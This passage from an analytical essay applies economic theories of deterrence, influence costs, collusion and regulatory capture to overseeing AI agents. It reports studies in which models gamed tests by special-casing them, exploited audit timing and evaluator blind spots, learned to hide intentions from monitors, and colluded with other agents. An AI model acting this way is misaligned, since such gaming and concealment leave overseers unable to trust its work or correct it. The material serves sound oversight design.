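They attribute the weakness of rare fines to the way training compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same prompt. With a 2 percent audit rate, the most heavily fined answer scored 28.7 units below the rest of its group, compared with 7.5 units at 20 percent and 1.3 without audits. A few fined answers therefore dominated each adjustment of the model's parameters. Rare audits also seem too infrequent to affect most groups. By simple arithmetic, only 15 percent of the groups of eight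 answers contain an audited answer at a 2 percent audit rate, compared with 83 percent at 20 percent. In groups without one, training rewards rent as before.

More audits also make the training signal reflect true quality more closely, which might have improved the answers without any deterrence. In the condition without fines, which tested this, correcting the scores of 5 percent of answers raised the win rate by 1.4 points. Adding a fine brought the gain to about 4 points, so the fines probably caused most of the improvement.

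These small models learned from fines they had already received. An agent that instead calculates from the audit policy might respond to a rare heavy fine as Becker predicted. Research on human offenders gives some reason to doubt this. Ozer and Nti (2026) note in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* that criminologists have found that the certainty of getting caught matters more than the severity of the punishment.

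### Audits the agent cannot foresee

If an agent can tell which one job in ten the overseer will check, it can behave well on that job and influence its evaluator on the other nine. Its chance of getting caught is then zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter it. Joshua Gans and Richard Holden examine this problem in *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026). Random oversight deters such agents only if they cannot learn beforehand which jobs will be checked.

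An agent that knows when it will be audited also makes the overseer's estimate of its violation rate unreliable. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, simulated an agent that knew which episodes faced an audit. It attempted a violation in 79 percent of all episodes, but the rate estimated from the audits was zero. Auditing a larger share of episodes does not make such an estimate valid. Zhu and colleagues recommend, as the default, starting a check only after the agent has acted, because such a check gives the agent no advance signs to detect. That is too late for irreversible actions, which the overseer must check beforehand and in secret. They have not established that current models look for signs of an audit unprompted.

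The same reasoning applies to tests before deployment. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyzes an agent that cannot tell a test from real use, and finds that this uncertainty both screens out misaligned agents and disciplines the ones that remain. In a simplified case, suppose an agent cares only about misbehaving once in real use, and the developer rejects it if it misbehaves in a test. Because the agent can't tell the two situations apart, it must misbehave with the same probability q in each. It succeeds only if it behaves in the test and then misbehaves in real use, which happens with probability q(1 − q). This is highest at q = 1/2, where the agent succeeds 25 percent of the time. With four tests before deployment, the best q falls to 1/5 and the chance of success to 8 percent.

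*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make an agent's behavior depend more on oversight, even when every training episode is monitored and the reward doesn't favor behaving well only when watched.

Auditors should keep the timing of audits secret, but not their existence. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the attack on Hugging Face, notes that agents that watch others misbehave without consequences will lower their estimate of the risk. The possibility of detection then gradually stops deterring them, unless they sometimes see others get caught. In that incident, the agents mistakenly believed there was a transcript check, but cheated anyway.

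### Giving the auditor a reason to audit

Becker's rule takes the audit rate as given, but an auditor that hardly ever finds anything has little reason to keep looking. Agarwal and colleagues model both sides of the relationship. A *solver* does the work, honestly or not, and an *auditor* decides whether to check it. The auditor earns c for every cheat it catches, loses f whenever it checks honest work, and pays a for each check. The two are in equilibrium when

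audit rate = G / F

share of honest work = (c − a) / (c + f)

F is the difference between what the solver receives when an audit finds honest work and what it receives when an audit finds cheating. With G at 10, F at 100, c at 20, a at 2 and f at 5, the auditor checks 10 percent of the work and 72 percent of the work is honest. If the overseer doubles the penalty F to 200, the audit rate falls to 5 percent, but the share of honest work stays at 72 percent because the auditor checks less often until cheating is worthwhile again. Doubling the auditor's reward for catching cheating raises the share of honest work to 84 percent.

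In practice, the solver and auditor may never settle at these rates. When the solver becomes more honest, the auditor checks less, which increases the solver's incentive to cheat. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards during training. A controlling program picks one of eight reward tables, trains both models with it for a while, and measures how good the results are for the principal. Over time, it picks the tables that work best more often.

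The experiment used two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined the task, and the auditor could write a test it expected the program to fail. Wrong programs fell from 62 to 29 percent of the solver's responses. The best of the alternatives, which used fixed rewards or trained the solver alone, ended at 60 percent. On a separate set of 400 problems, wrong programs made up 57 percent of responses, compared with 84 percent for one fixed-reward version. However, the solver declined far more of those problems and solved fewer of them, and by the principal's measure of value it did worse there than the untrained model. The experiment also used only one training run per method and tasks where tests settle what is correct, so it is better evidence for the general idea of rewarding auditors than for this particular scheme.

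A simpler remedy is to fix the audit rate by rule, so that it doesn't depend on the auditor's incentives. The reward then only needs to ensure that the auditor checks carefully and does not collude with the solver.

### What agents do when told of an audit

Telling an agent about an audit takes almost no effort, and several experiments in 2026 tested whether it helps. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave 60 coding tasks to Claude Sonnet 5.5. The visible tests contradicted the specification, so the model could pass them only by cheating. Without an audit notice, it cheated on 22 of the tasks. Ghosh then added one sentence to the model's instructions.

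| Added sentence | Tasks on which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work | 6 of 60 |
| The session is recorded | 6 of 60 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 of 60 |

The model did about as well as before on tasks it could solve honestly. Becker's model does not explain this pattern, since none of the sentences mentioned a penalty and the most effective one mentioned no observer. Stating the rule may have clarified what the user wanted. All the cheats were special cases written into the program, which is reward hacking within fixed rules, so the effect might differ for attempts to influence an evaluator.

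A warning could move cheating to where the agent thinks nobody is looking. To test this, Ghosh offered the model a second command line and falsely described it as unrecorded. The model cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, but never through the second command line. The experiment could reliably have detected a full return to the old rate of cheating, but it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a return halfway to that rate.

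Asking for a final report helped too. In the first round of the study, which covered three Claude models, all 55 cheats appeared in the reports Ghosh requested. Sonnet and the larger Opus had mentioned none of their 52 before being asked. The models that AISI questioned were less candid, so asking for a report cannot replace an audit.

Warnings had less effect in tests that covered models from more developers. Ozer and Nti ran 600 attempts at similar tasks with five models, and in half of the attempts they told the model that a human auditor would review every file change. The effect was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypotheses. A sentence stating that the specification takes priority over the tests worked far better. No model cheated in any of the 280 attempts that included it, although GPT-5.6 had cheated in 86 percent of its earlier attempts.

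*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) reports a later randomized experiment with 420 teams of three agents, who were told not to discuss their tasks. The researchers told half of the teams that a human auditor would read their chat. In these teams, 6.3 percent of agents discussed their tasks, compared with 3.2 percent in the others, although the researchers had expected the warning to reduce discussion. In most of the messages, agents pointed out the faulty test, and in some they addressed the team lead. They may have used the audited chat to reach someone who could fix the problem. In an analysis that the researchers classed as exploratory, cheating was only slightly less common in the audited teams, at about 59 percent compared with 64 percent. One reason for the small effect may be that the warning concerned the chat and not the code.

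An overseer should state the rule before announcing an audit. If agents still cheat once the rule is clear, they probably have not misunderstood the task, so a penalty is easier to justify.

### Whether penalties teach concealment

Becker's rule assumes the overseer sets the chance of getting caught, but an agent may be able to lower it. Suppose the fine is 150 and audits catch 10 percent of cases. The expected penalty is 15, enough to deter an agent that would gain 10 from influencing its overseer. If the agent learns to halve its chance of getting caught, the expected penalty falls to 7.5, which is less than the gain. A heavier fine also makes concealment more valuable. Halving the chance saves the agent 7.5 when the fine is 150, and 50 when the fine is 1,000.

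The best-known evidence comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025). As Ghosh summarizes the results, a monitor that read a model's written reasoning caught two kinds of cheating 95 percent of the time, while one that saw only actions and outputs caught them 60 percent of the time. But when training penalized the model too strongly for what the monitor found, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating, which deprived the overseer of its best source of evidence.

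Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, looked for the conditions under which this happens. They trained a small model on coding tasks where it could overwrite the tests, and penalized it whenever a monitor detected cheating. With an ordinary model judge or a detector that read the model's internal activity, most training runs still ended in cheating, because the model had learned what the monitor overlooked. The penalty itself had encouraged evaluator manipulation. For instance, explanations after the code appeared in 5 percent of cheating answers without a judge and in 29 percent with one.

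Artificial monitors that made mistakes at random did better, even when they started out less accurate, because their mistakes had no pattern to exploit. With a random monitor that was right 90 percent of the time, cheating earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, so the reward favored honest work. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it will stay, and overseers can learn more from its accuracy on the trained model's latest answers.

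Wong and colleagues also found that frequent or heavy penalties suppressed cheating more but led the model to learn evasion more often, because the monitor's verdict came to dominate the reward. This seems to contradict the experiment in which frequent light fines worked best. The results probably differ because frequent checks are safest when they are hard to fool. Wang and colleagues audited with reward models much larger than the evaluator under attack, while the monitors Wong and colleagues used had weaknesses the model could find.

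*Deviant Machines* proposes that an overseer penalize some signals and only monitor others. The overseer could penalize tampering that it finds by comparing files, and read the agent's reasoning only to learn what to look for next. It could also drop a suspicious attempt from training, so that the attempt earns neither a reward nor a penalty, and then fix the loophole. If the overseer does nothing, training reinforces the cheat. Reducing the gain from cheating is less likely to teach the agent concealment, and Wong and colleagues found that adding easier problems to the training set made cheating less common.

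Weak enforcement may achieve very little. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* models a firm that can respond to a sanction by redesigning its violation, so that the regulator has to detect it again. Until the regulator's investment passes a threshold, more monitoring may only add to its workload. An AI agent that finds a new way to break the rules after every penalty would put its overseer in the same position.

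### Choosing an audit policy

An overseer must first decide which reports to audit. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a principal that rewards agents according to what they report about themselves and can verify some of the reports. An agent considering a false report compares the reward for lying, minus the expected penalty, with the reward for telling the truth. Suppose sub-agents receive 10 units of compute for a routine job, 20 for a hard one and 40 for a very hard one, and the penalty for a detected false claim is 100 units. To deter an agent with a routine job from lying, the allocator must audit just over 10 percent of the claims for 20 units and just over 30 percent of the claims for 40. It needn't audit claims for 10, because nobody gains by making one falsely.

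An audit should also examine the work itself, because a visible symptom of bad work is easy to change. Wang and colleagues tried two substitutes that take less work than audits: a penalty for long answers and a rule that counted only the lower of two evaluators' scores. The win rates were 60.4 and 61.4 percent, both worse than with no audits.

The minimum audit rate is the gain from cheating divided by the largest penalty the agent can suffer, and the overseer has to raise it to allow for cheating that an audit would miss. If audits take a lot of resources, the overseer may do better to tolerate some small false claims than to deter all of them. Das and colleagues also found that, under their assumptions, the principal gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing how many agents make each claim, so a fixed schedule is enough. But they assume so many agents that no single report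 changes the overall pattern, which isn't true of an allocator with five sub-agents.

The overseer must then decide whether to audit answers at random or target suspicious ones. Wang and colleagues also tested auditing an answer whenever the Qwen evaluator scored it much higher than the Llama evaluator did. These targeted audits produced the highest win rate of any partial audit, 73.1 percent, but the share of answers audited rose from the planned 5 percent to 8.2 percent as the model changed. Targeted audits achieved no more per audit than random audits at the 5 percent rate.

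Targeted audits also give the model a threshold to stay under. Economists who study taxes look for *bunching*, an unusually high number of taxpayers just below the income at which a higher rate begins. Wang and colleagues found 3.7 percent more answers than expected just below their audit threshold, compared with 0.1 percent more under random audits. The margin of error on the difference just includes zero, so this is weak evidence of evasion. A reasonable policy is to audit a fixed share of jobs at random, which gives an unbiased estimate of how common influence is, and to spend the rest of the budget on suspicious cases.

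The overseer sets the size of the penalty last, because it depends on the other choices. Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty never hurts the principal, but in their model audits make no mistakes and the principal sticks to its announced audit rates. Real checks sometimes accuse honest agents. Suppose, loosely following *Blackwell Boundaries*, that an overseer reviews work in blocks of ten tasks and restricts the agent if the review flags any of them. If the review flags 2 percent of honest tasks and 20 percent of dishonest ones, an honest agent loses its access after 18 percent of blocks, and an agent that cheats once loses it after 33 percent. Cheating raises the risk by only 15 percentage points, so deterring a gain of 10 requires a penalty of about 67. An honest agent then loses an average of 12 per block. Requiring a second, independent check before any restriction would cut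 most of that loss. If the second check had the same error rates, the two checks together would wrongly flag only 0.04 percent of honest tasks, but they would also catch only 4 percent of dishonest ones, and the penalty would have to rise to about 250.

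## Designing evaluators and allocation rules that are harder to capture

Audits and penalties make it riskier for an agent to influence its overseer, but they don't reduce the overseer's power. An operator can also limit what the overseer decides, reduce what an agent gains from a favorable decision, or divide the decision among several overseers. Economists have studied all of these remedies in firms and governments, and each has drawbacks.

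### Giving the overseer less to decide

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts introduced the theory of *influence costs* in 1988 and developed it in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, edited by Alt and Shepsle (1990). They ask what limits the size of firms, since one large firm should be able to do everything that many small firms can do, and more, if its head office intervened in the divisions only when that would help. Milgrom and Roberts argue that no head office can limit itself in this way, because the power to make useful interventions is also a power to make harmful ones. A harmful intervention may still benefit someone in the firm, so people will spend time trying to bring it about.

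Influence costs include the time people spend on persuasion, the bad decisions that result when they distort or withhold information, and the losses from rules the firm adopts only to discourage influence. Tullock's contest measures only the effort spent on persuasion. Milgrom and Roberts also argue that rents cause waste when any central authority creates them, not just a government. This supports applying the theory to an agent that divides compute.

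One of Milgrom and Roberts's examples is Tenneco, an American conglomerate that bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Within a year, Houston had lost 34 percent of its management and 25 percent of its exploration staff. Houston had paid key people large bonuses, but a Tenneco executive said Tenneco had to apply the same standard of pay to everyone. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that Tenneco misjudged the effect of cutting pay, or that employees elsewhere in the company envied Houston's bonuses. They infer this from the outcome and have no direct evidence of lobbying.

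An overseer that resolved to ignore attempts at influence would have trouble keeping to it. Suppose a firm promises to promote its most productive employee. When the time comes, it will prefer the candidate who is best qualified for the new job. Employees expect this, so they spend working hours on their credentials. Similarly, an allocator may announce that it will refuse all requests for extra compute. If a worker agent then reports that a half-finished job will fail without more, the allocator's best decision is to grant the request. Worker agents that expect this have a reason to report emergencies.

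The firm can commit itself only by giving up discretion, either by adopting a fixed rule or by restricting who may talk to the decision maker. Either way, it loses useful information. The loss is smallest when a decision matters a lot to the agents but little to the organization. If two worker agents would make equally good use of some compute, the allocator learns almost nothing useful from their arguments, but each has a lot to gain by arguing.

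De Beers, which supplied over 80 percent of the world diamond market in 1980, offered each buyer a box of rough stones at a fixed price. Buyers could inspect the stones for as long as they liked but could not negotiate, and De Beers stopped inviting those who refused their box. This saved both sides the work of valuing every stone in order to haggle over it. An allocator could similarly assign tasks to worker agents in fixed bundles, so that the agents don't spend effort competing for the easy ones.

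Some universities make each school cover its costs from its own revenue, which gives schools less to gain by complaining that others receive more. An operator can likewise give each project a compute budget that the allocator cannot reassign. But one project may then have idle compute while another runs short.

Limiting discretion carries over well to AI agents because an operator can keep the workers' messages out of the allocator's input altogether, instead of relying on a promise not to listen, which a human executive can always break. But the operator can later let the messages back in, and a fixed rule gives agents a reason to inflate whatever quantity it uses, as Krueger found with factory capacity in India.

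### When to stop listening

Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, worked out when a decision maker does better by closing the door. In one version of the model, a manager makes two decisions that also affect a colleague. Neither of them knows the true state of affairs, but both will see a signal of it, such as the results of a survey. The colleague can tilt the signal beforehand, for instance by changing the wording of the questions, and tilting it twice as far costs four times as much. The colleague tilts it by

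2·α·Δ·φ

where α is how much the colleague cares about each decision, Δ is the distance between the two managers' ideal decisions, and φ is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the decision maker puts on the signal.

The decision maker expects the colleague to tilt the signal and subtracts the expected amount, so the decisions are the same as they would be without the tilt. The colleague still has to waste effort tilting the signal, because the decision maker would subtract that amount even from an untilted one.

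Closing the door means deciding without the signal. If both managers care equally (α = 1), this saves influence effort of 2φ²Δ² and loses information worth 2φV, where V is the variance of the true state and measures how uncertain the decision maker is without the signal. The same calculation applies to an orchestrating agent that sets the compute for two jobs after reading a worker agent's report, if the worker always wants more than the orchestrator thinks right.

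| Uncertainty (V) | Disagreement (Δ) | Weight on the report (φ) | Cost of influence | Value of the information | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Closed door |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Open door |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Open door |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.4 | Open door |

The last row differs from the first only in giving the report less weight. Doubling the weight doubles the value of the information but quadruples the harm from influence, so the overseer can be worse off trusting a report heavily than trusting it a little. Powell also allows for a partial restriction, which makes the signal noisier. By these formulas, the best weight is V/(2Δ²), or one-eighth when V is 1 and Δ is 2.

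Powell uses the model to question the common inference that rigid management practices make firms perform worse. Firms with such practices do tend to perform worse than others, but they may have adopted them because their managers disagree so much. In that case, removing the practices would make matters worse. An operator who finds that teams with fixed compute quotas do poorly should check whether the quotas are the cause before abolishing them.

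A policy of refusing to hear from people who want to influence a decision is hard to maintain, even when it is useful. Once the policy has deterred them from distorting their information, everyone would gain if the decision-maker listened at the last minute. Firms get around this by making decisions early, or by giving them to people whom nobody can persuade.

Powell's model assumes that the decision maker knows exactly how much to discount attempts at influence, but an AI overseer may not. In Microsoft's simulated market, customers' agents accepted the first proposal far too often. When the overseer discounts too little, influence also makes its decision worse, which strengthens the case for preventing agents from lobbying it. But the model also leaves out the useful facts that an agent may find while trying to persuade. A worker agent that wants more compute, for example, may measure how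 long each part of its program takes. An operator can keep some of that benefit by letting the allocator read only claims that a program can check, such as running times, and removing the free text around them.

### Changing the prize

An overseer can also discourage lobbying by reducing what agents gain from a favorable decision. Milgrom and Roberts point to Japanese firms, which involved their employees extensively in decisions without encouraging much lobbying. Key employees had jobs for life, people of the same age earned similar pay, and promotion depended largely on seniority, so an employee had little to gain by swaying a decision.

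Agents compete for the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. If an allocator gives the winner 60 units of compute and the loser 40, instead of 100 and 0, only 20 units are at stake. Two equal agents in a contest with a decisiveness (r) of 1 then spend a total of 10 units competing, instead of 50.

The allocator can instead keep the prize at 100 and make the contest less decisive. Lowering r from 2 to 0.5 cuts the two agents' total spending from 100 to 25, but it also weakens the reward for real quality. If one of two evenly matched agents improves its entry by 10 percent, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 54.8 percent when r is 2, a gain worth 4.8, but only to 51.2 percent when r is 0.5, a gain worth 1.2.

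To separate the two effects, suppose each agent's strength in the contest is w^a × m^b, where w is its effort on work, m is its effort on influence, and a and b are how strongly the evaluator responds to each. Two equal agents competing for a prize worth V then spend a total of aV/2 on work and bV/2 on influence.

| Rule, with a prize of 100 | a | b | Spent on work | Spent on influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
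| Decisive contest (r = 2) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75 | 25 |
| Less decisive contest (r = 0.5) | 0.375 | 0.125 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| Decisive contest, with the agents' reports hidden | 1.5 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

Making the contest less decisive reduces influence by about 19 units and work by about 56 units. The change is not worthwhile if the work is useful to the principal, but it is if the agents compete only through arguments, because then there is no work to lose. If the evaluator can judge the work without the report, hiding the report is better than changing the prize.

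A more drastic option is to allocate compute by lottery among all the agents that pass a fixed test. Agents then gain nothing by looking better than the test requires. However, the best of ten qualified agents wins only one time in ten. If it would produce 20 more units of value with the compute than each of the others, the principal loses 18 units on average compared with always choosing the best agent.

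Drawing lots also shifts the competition to the qualifying test. With nine qualified agents and a prize of 100, a tenth agent that passes by deception gains a one-in-ten chance, worth 10. The test still needs protection, but the gain from cheating is much smaller than in a contest for the whole prize. Equal shares avoid luck, though some compute will go to agents that have no use for it. Under either rule, the operator must stop agents from using copies of themselves to claim extra tickets or shares.

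These remedies work better for dividing compute and tasks than for training. Some training methods rescale scores within each group of attempts, which cancels the effect of shrinking every difference in score. Where shrinking the differences has an effect, it also gives the model less to learn from.

### Dividing the overseers

So far the overseer has been the target of influence, but it may also make a deal with the agent. Tirole studied this in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), the working paper for a 1986 article, using a hierarchy of a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In one example, an engineer inspects a sample of the parts a worker makes and reports the number of faulty ones to the owner. If the worker and the engineer can't make side deals, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the owner learns everything the engineer knows.

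If the worker and the engineer can make side deals, the worker can reward the engineer for hiding faults. In the example, the report is the owner's only information about quality, so it becomes worthless and hiring an engineer is pointless. These hidden rewards are seldom money. Workers whose foreman protects them may spare him strikes and complaints, and defense contractors hire officials they have dealt with.

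Tirole argues that the threat of deals between supervisors and agents explains why organizations keep relationships short, move supervisors between jobs, hire outside auditors and rely on impersonal rules. Some organizations also give a supervisor a fixed total to divide among several agents. The supervisor then cannot benefit the whole group by inflating everyone's marks, but can still favor one member.

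An operator can make relationships between AI agents shorter than any firm could make those between its employees. A model judge that starts each job with an empty memory has no existing relationship to protect, and an agent has little to offer a judge whose reward does not depend on anything the agent controls. That changes if agents take turns as workers and reviewers, because an agent that reviews another's work leniently may get a lenient review in return.

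Tirole's remedies are weaker against overseers that collude without getting anything in return. If a judge and a worker are copies of one model and prefer the same outcome, they don't need a side payment to collude. The agents that attacked Hugging Face helped one another without side payments.

An agent may also pay a supervisor to stop monitoring it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore it if monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost. The operator of an AI evaluator can often check the logs to see whether the evaluator opened the files it was supposed to read.

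#### Splitting the evidence

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that a government can protect itself against capture by dividing regulatory tasks among several regulators, even if all are self-interested. Each has less discretion than a single regulator would. The result holds when regulators propose deals that the firm will accept whatever its circumstances.

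An invented example shows why that condition helps. An overseer that has seen all the evidence knows its silence is worth 10 to the agent and can demand up to 10. If the overseer has seen only half the evidence, it can't tell whether its silence is worth 10 or 4. If it wants the agent to accept in either case, it can demand only 4, and the principal can get an honest report by paying the overseer slightly more than 4.

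Dividing oversight among several evaluators makes coordination harder. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) found that having two regulators instead of one reduces the rent that the firm keeps but also makes resource allocation less efficient. For AI agents, an evaluator that sees only part of a program may miss faults that appear when the parts run together.

Powell also considers dividing decisions between the managers. If each controls one decision, each tries to influence the other. When the stakes are equal, the total amount of influence is the same as when one manager controls both decisions, but the total cost is half as much. One manager who tilts the signal by 2 bears a cost of 2, while two managers who each tilt it by 1 bear a cost of one-half each. Rules therefore don't need to be as rigid under divided control as under central control.

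#### When the overseers are copies or relatives

Separate overseers add protection only to the extent that they fail in different cases. Suppose two evaluators each miss 20 percent of manipulated reports, and the operator investigates if either one objects. The share of manipulated reports that both miss is

q² + c·q(1 − q)

where q is the miss rate of each evaluator and c is the correlation between their mistakes.

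| Correlation between mistakes (c) | Manipulated reports that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

Two copies of one model with the same instructions and evidence will often be near the bottom row. An agent whose argument works on one copy can expect it to work on the other. The copies may differ if they receive different evidence or look for different kinds of faults.

Using evaluators from different model families is a sensible precaution, partly because models tend to favor their own family's answers. But small evaluators from a model's own family were not noticeably easier to exploit than others, and training on the lower of two evaluators' scores produced worse answers than training on one evaluator's scores without audits. The operator should therefore measure c rather than infer it from who developed the evaluators, for example by planting reports with known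 false claims and counting how often both evaluators miss the same ones.

### Watching the overseer's own incentives

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the theory and evidence on how industries influence their regulators. It covers three-level hierarchies like Tirole's, lobbying by supplying information, coercive pressure, and "revolving doors", through which regulators move to jobs in the industry.

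Most of these channels have a counterpart among AI agents. A worker agent supplies information whenever it reports on its own progress. It could pressure an evaluator by appealing every unfavorable verdict until the evaluator runs out of time. A developer can also end up choosing evaluators that favor the agents, which is easier to overlook. If the developer replaces evaluators that slow down training or draw many complaints, lenient evaluators will tend to remain, even if no agent tried to influence one.

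Moss and Carpenter review this literature and conclude that capture is a matter of degree, and that compelling evidence no longer supports the older, more extreme accounts. An operator should likewise ask which of an overseer's decisions have shifted, and by how much, before discarding it as captured.

Forbidding every suspicious relationship may go too far. In 2021, De Chiara and Schwarz modeled the revolving door, in which regulators later take jobs at firms they regulated. An open door encourages collusion because it shows publicly that a firm is committed to rewarding lenient regulators. But they found that allowing these jobs depending on what the regulator reported is usually more efficient than banning them completely. A team of agents could similarly let a reviewer later work with an agent it judged unless an audit finds that the review was too lenient. This rule matters only if the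 reviewer has a stake in that later work.

#### When the overseer collects the rent

An overseer may also use its power for its own benefit. In 1987 the legal scholar Fred McChesney described *rent extraction*, in which politicians threaten an industry with new rules to get support or payments for leaving it alone. Industries with large investments that they can't move are especially vulnerable to such threats.

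A worker agent with a half-finished job is in a similar position. Suppose the finished job is worth 60 to the worker, which has spent 40 on it and must spend another 15. If the allocator threatens to cut off its compute, the worker would give up anything below 45 to continue, although it stood to gain only 5 when it started. An orchestrating agent scored partly on its workers' ratings could use this threat to demand good ratings. The operator would then see satisfied workers and a highly rated orchestrating agent. Guaranteeing each worker's compute until its job ends removes the threat, but prevents the allocator from stopping a job that has become pointless. The operator could let a separate program stop such jobs by a fixed rule.

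Milgrom and Roberts describe a less deliberate failure, in which managers intervene because they feel they are paid to manage. An evaluator rewarded for every fault it finds has a similar reason to find faults in good work. It should instead be rewarded when later evidence confirms its verdict, favorable or not. Tirole's model also supports this, since a supervisor who can bear the risk and whose income depends on the final result has no reason to cover for the agent. The difficulty is that somebody must eventually learn the true result.

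### Proposals for AI agents

Several authors have proposed ways to apply these ideas to AI. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) compares current training methods to a city without property rights, where police must supervise every transaction. Chai proposes building an AI system from five modules (exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation) that compete for limited computing resources. If one module fabricated a fact, the knowledge module would detect the conflict, and the offending module would lose resources in later rounds. People would define the modules, set the starting rules and monitor how the system developed.

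The proposal is conceptual, and Chai reports no experiment. Its main weakness for preventing capture is that it allocates resources according to each module's demonstrated performance, so a module could gain by influencing how that performance is measured. The design moves the evaluator inside the system but doesn't explain how to protect it.

Chai's warning sign for rent-seeking is more useful. A module may be gaming the competition if its share of resources keeps growing without a matching improvement in performance. Operators can apply this test to teams of agents now. If a worker's share of compute rises from 20 to 40 percent while its share of independently verified results stays at 20 percent, the operator should find out why. There may be an innocent reason, such as the worker being given harder jobs.

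*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) sets out seven principles for groups of agents that work together over long periods, using scientific publishing as the main example. Agents' operators would earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them to submit their own. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and would record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. An independent appeal could overturn a decision.

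Another principle is to separate judging whether a paper is sound from deciding how much attention it deserves. For AI agents, this means separating the evaluator from the allocator. An agent that deceived the reviewer would get its paper published but would not automatically receive more resources.

Törnberg acknowledges that agents may write superficial reviews to collect credits, and that promoting the reviewers with the best records may concentrate power. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that applies five of the principles, and proposes experiments in which matched groups of agents do the same tasks under different rules. The article reports no results from the journal or the experiments.

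In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) divide the measures that people use against collusion into five groups (sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance) and look for an AI version of each. The remedies above leave out leniency. Competition authorities often spare the first cartel member to confess, which gives every member a reason to confess before the others. The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros this way.

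An operator could similarly reward the first agent that reports a plan to mislead an evaluator. This might have helped in July 2026, when only a handful of agents considered alerting a human. But Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might file false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. An agent might also collude without recognizing that it is colluding, so it would not know it had anything to report.

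Some of the measures interfere with each other. Restricting messages between agents makes secret plans harder to form but may also make them harder to report. Publishing every bid helps outsiders detect corruption, but it also lets cartel members check whether the others are keeping to their agreement. An operator can avoid the second conflict by showing overseers the full record and each agent only its own part.

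#### Which measures have evidence behind them

Idowu and colleagues cite simulations that tested some of these measures. In one, from 2024, simple learning programs that set prices learned to collude, and a large enough penalty for pricing above the market average reduced the collusion almost to zero. In a 2025 study, language models colluded less when there were more of them and when they ran on different algorithms. Törnberg also cites a 2026 study of rules against collusion among language models in simulated markets.

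In these experiments, sellers collude against buyers, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents that capture an overseer. A program can compare a price with the market average, but there is often no equally simple way to check whether an evaluator was too generous. Powell, Tirole, and Laffont and Martimort base their arguments for closed doors and separate overseers on mathematical models of people and firms. More direct evidence supports audits and monitors during training, though it comes mostly from small models.

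### What carries over from human institutions, and what AI adds

Human institutions resist capture partly because of conditions that AI agents do not share.

| Restraint among people | Why it is weaker for AI agents | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | No public can vote out an evaluator, and most users never see its decisions | An operator who reviews samples of decisions and can replace the evaluator |
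| Legal punishment | An agent has no money or liberty to lose | Liability for the company that runs the agent, and limits on the agent's access |
| Reputation | A developer can release a slightly changed model under a new name | Records attached to the operator and to the model's origin |
| Free-riding among those who seek influence | Copies may share a goal and help each other at no cost to themselves | Fewer messages between agents, and separate rewards |
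| Career rewards for honest officials | An evaluator may have no interest in its own future | Reward during training for verdicts that later evidence confirms |

The substitutes depend more on the operator. Voters can remove a politician whom lobbyists have won over, even if no other official objects. If an operator is content with a captured evaluator, perhaps because its high scores make the product look good, the agents being evaluated have no reason to complain. Törnberg therefore wants those who direct AI institutions to be accountable to the people the institutions affect.

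Operators of AI agents can also record everything an overseer reads and writes, including its exchanges with the agents it judges. Governments cannot monitor their officials this completely, because an official can meet a lobbyist in private. An operator's records are useful only if agents cannot alter them and someone examines them.

An operator can also rerun an AI allocator's decisions with one detail changed, which wouldn't work with a human committee because its members would remember the cases. For example, the allocator could decide 200 past cases twice, once with the original requests and once with the same facts in plain wording. If 30 decisions change, the operator should also rerun the original requests unchanged, because a model may give different answers to identical input. If 10 decisions change in that second comparison, wording probably accounts for about 20 of the 30, or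 10 percent of all cases. The operator can run the same test for the agents' names or the order in which their requests arrive.

Finally, an operator can restore an overseer to an earlier state. This erases any relationship or false belief the overseer has picked up from the agents, which is more than staff rotation can achieve. But the restored overseer has the same weaknesses, and if the agents still have notes on which arguments worked, they can use those arguments again at once. The operator therefore needs to clear the notes and correct those weaknesses before putting the overseer back to work.
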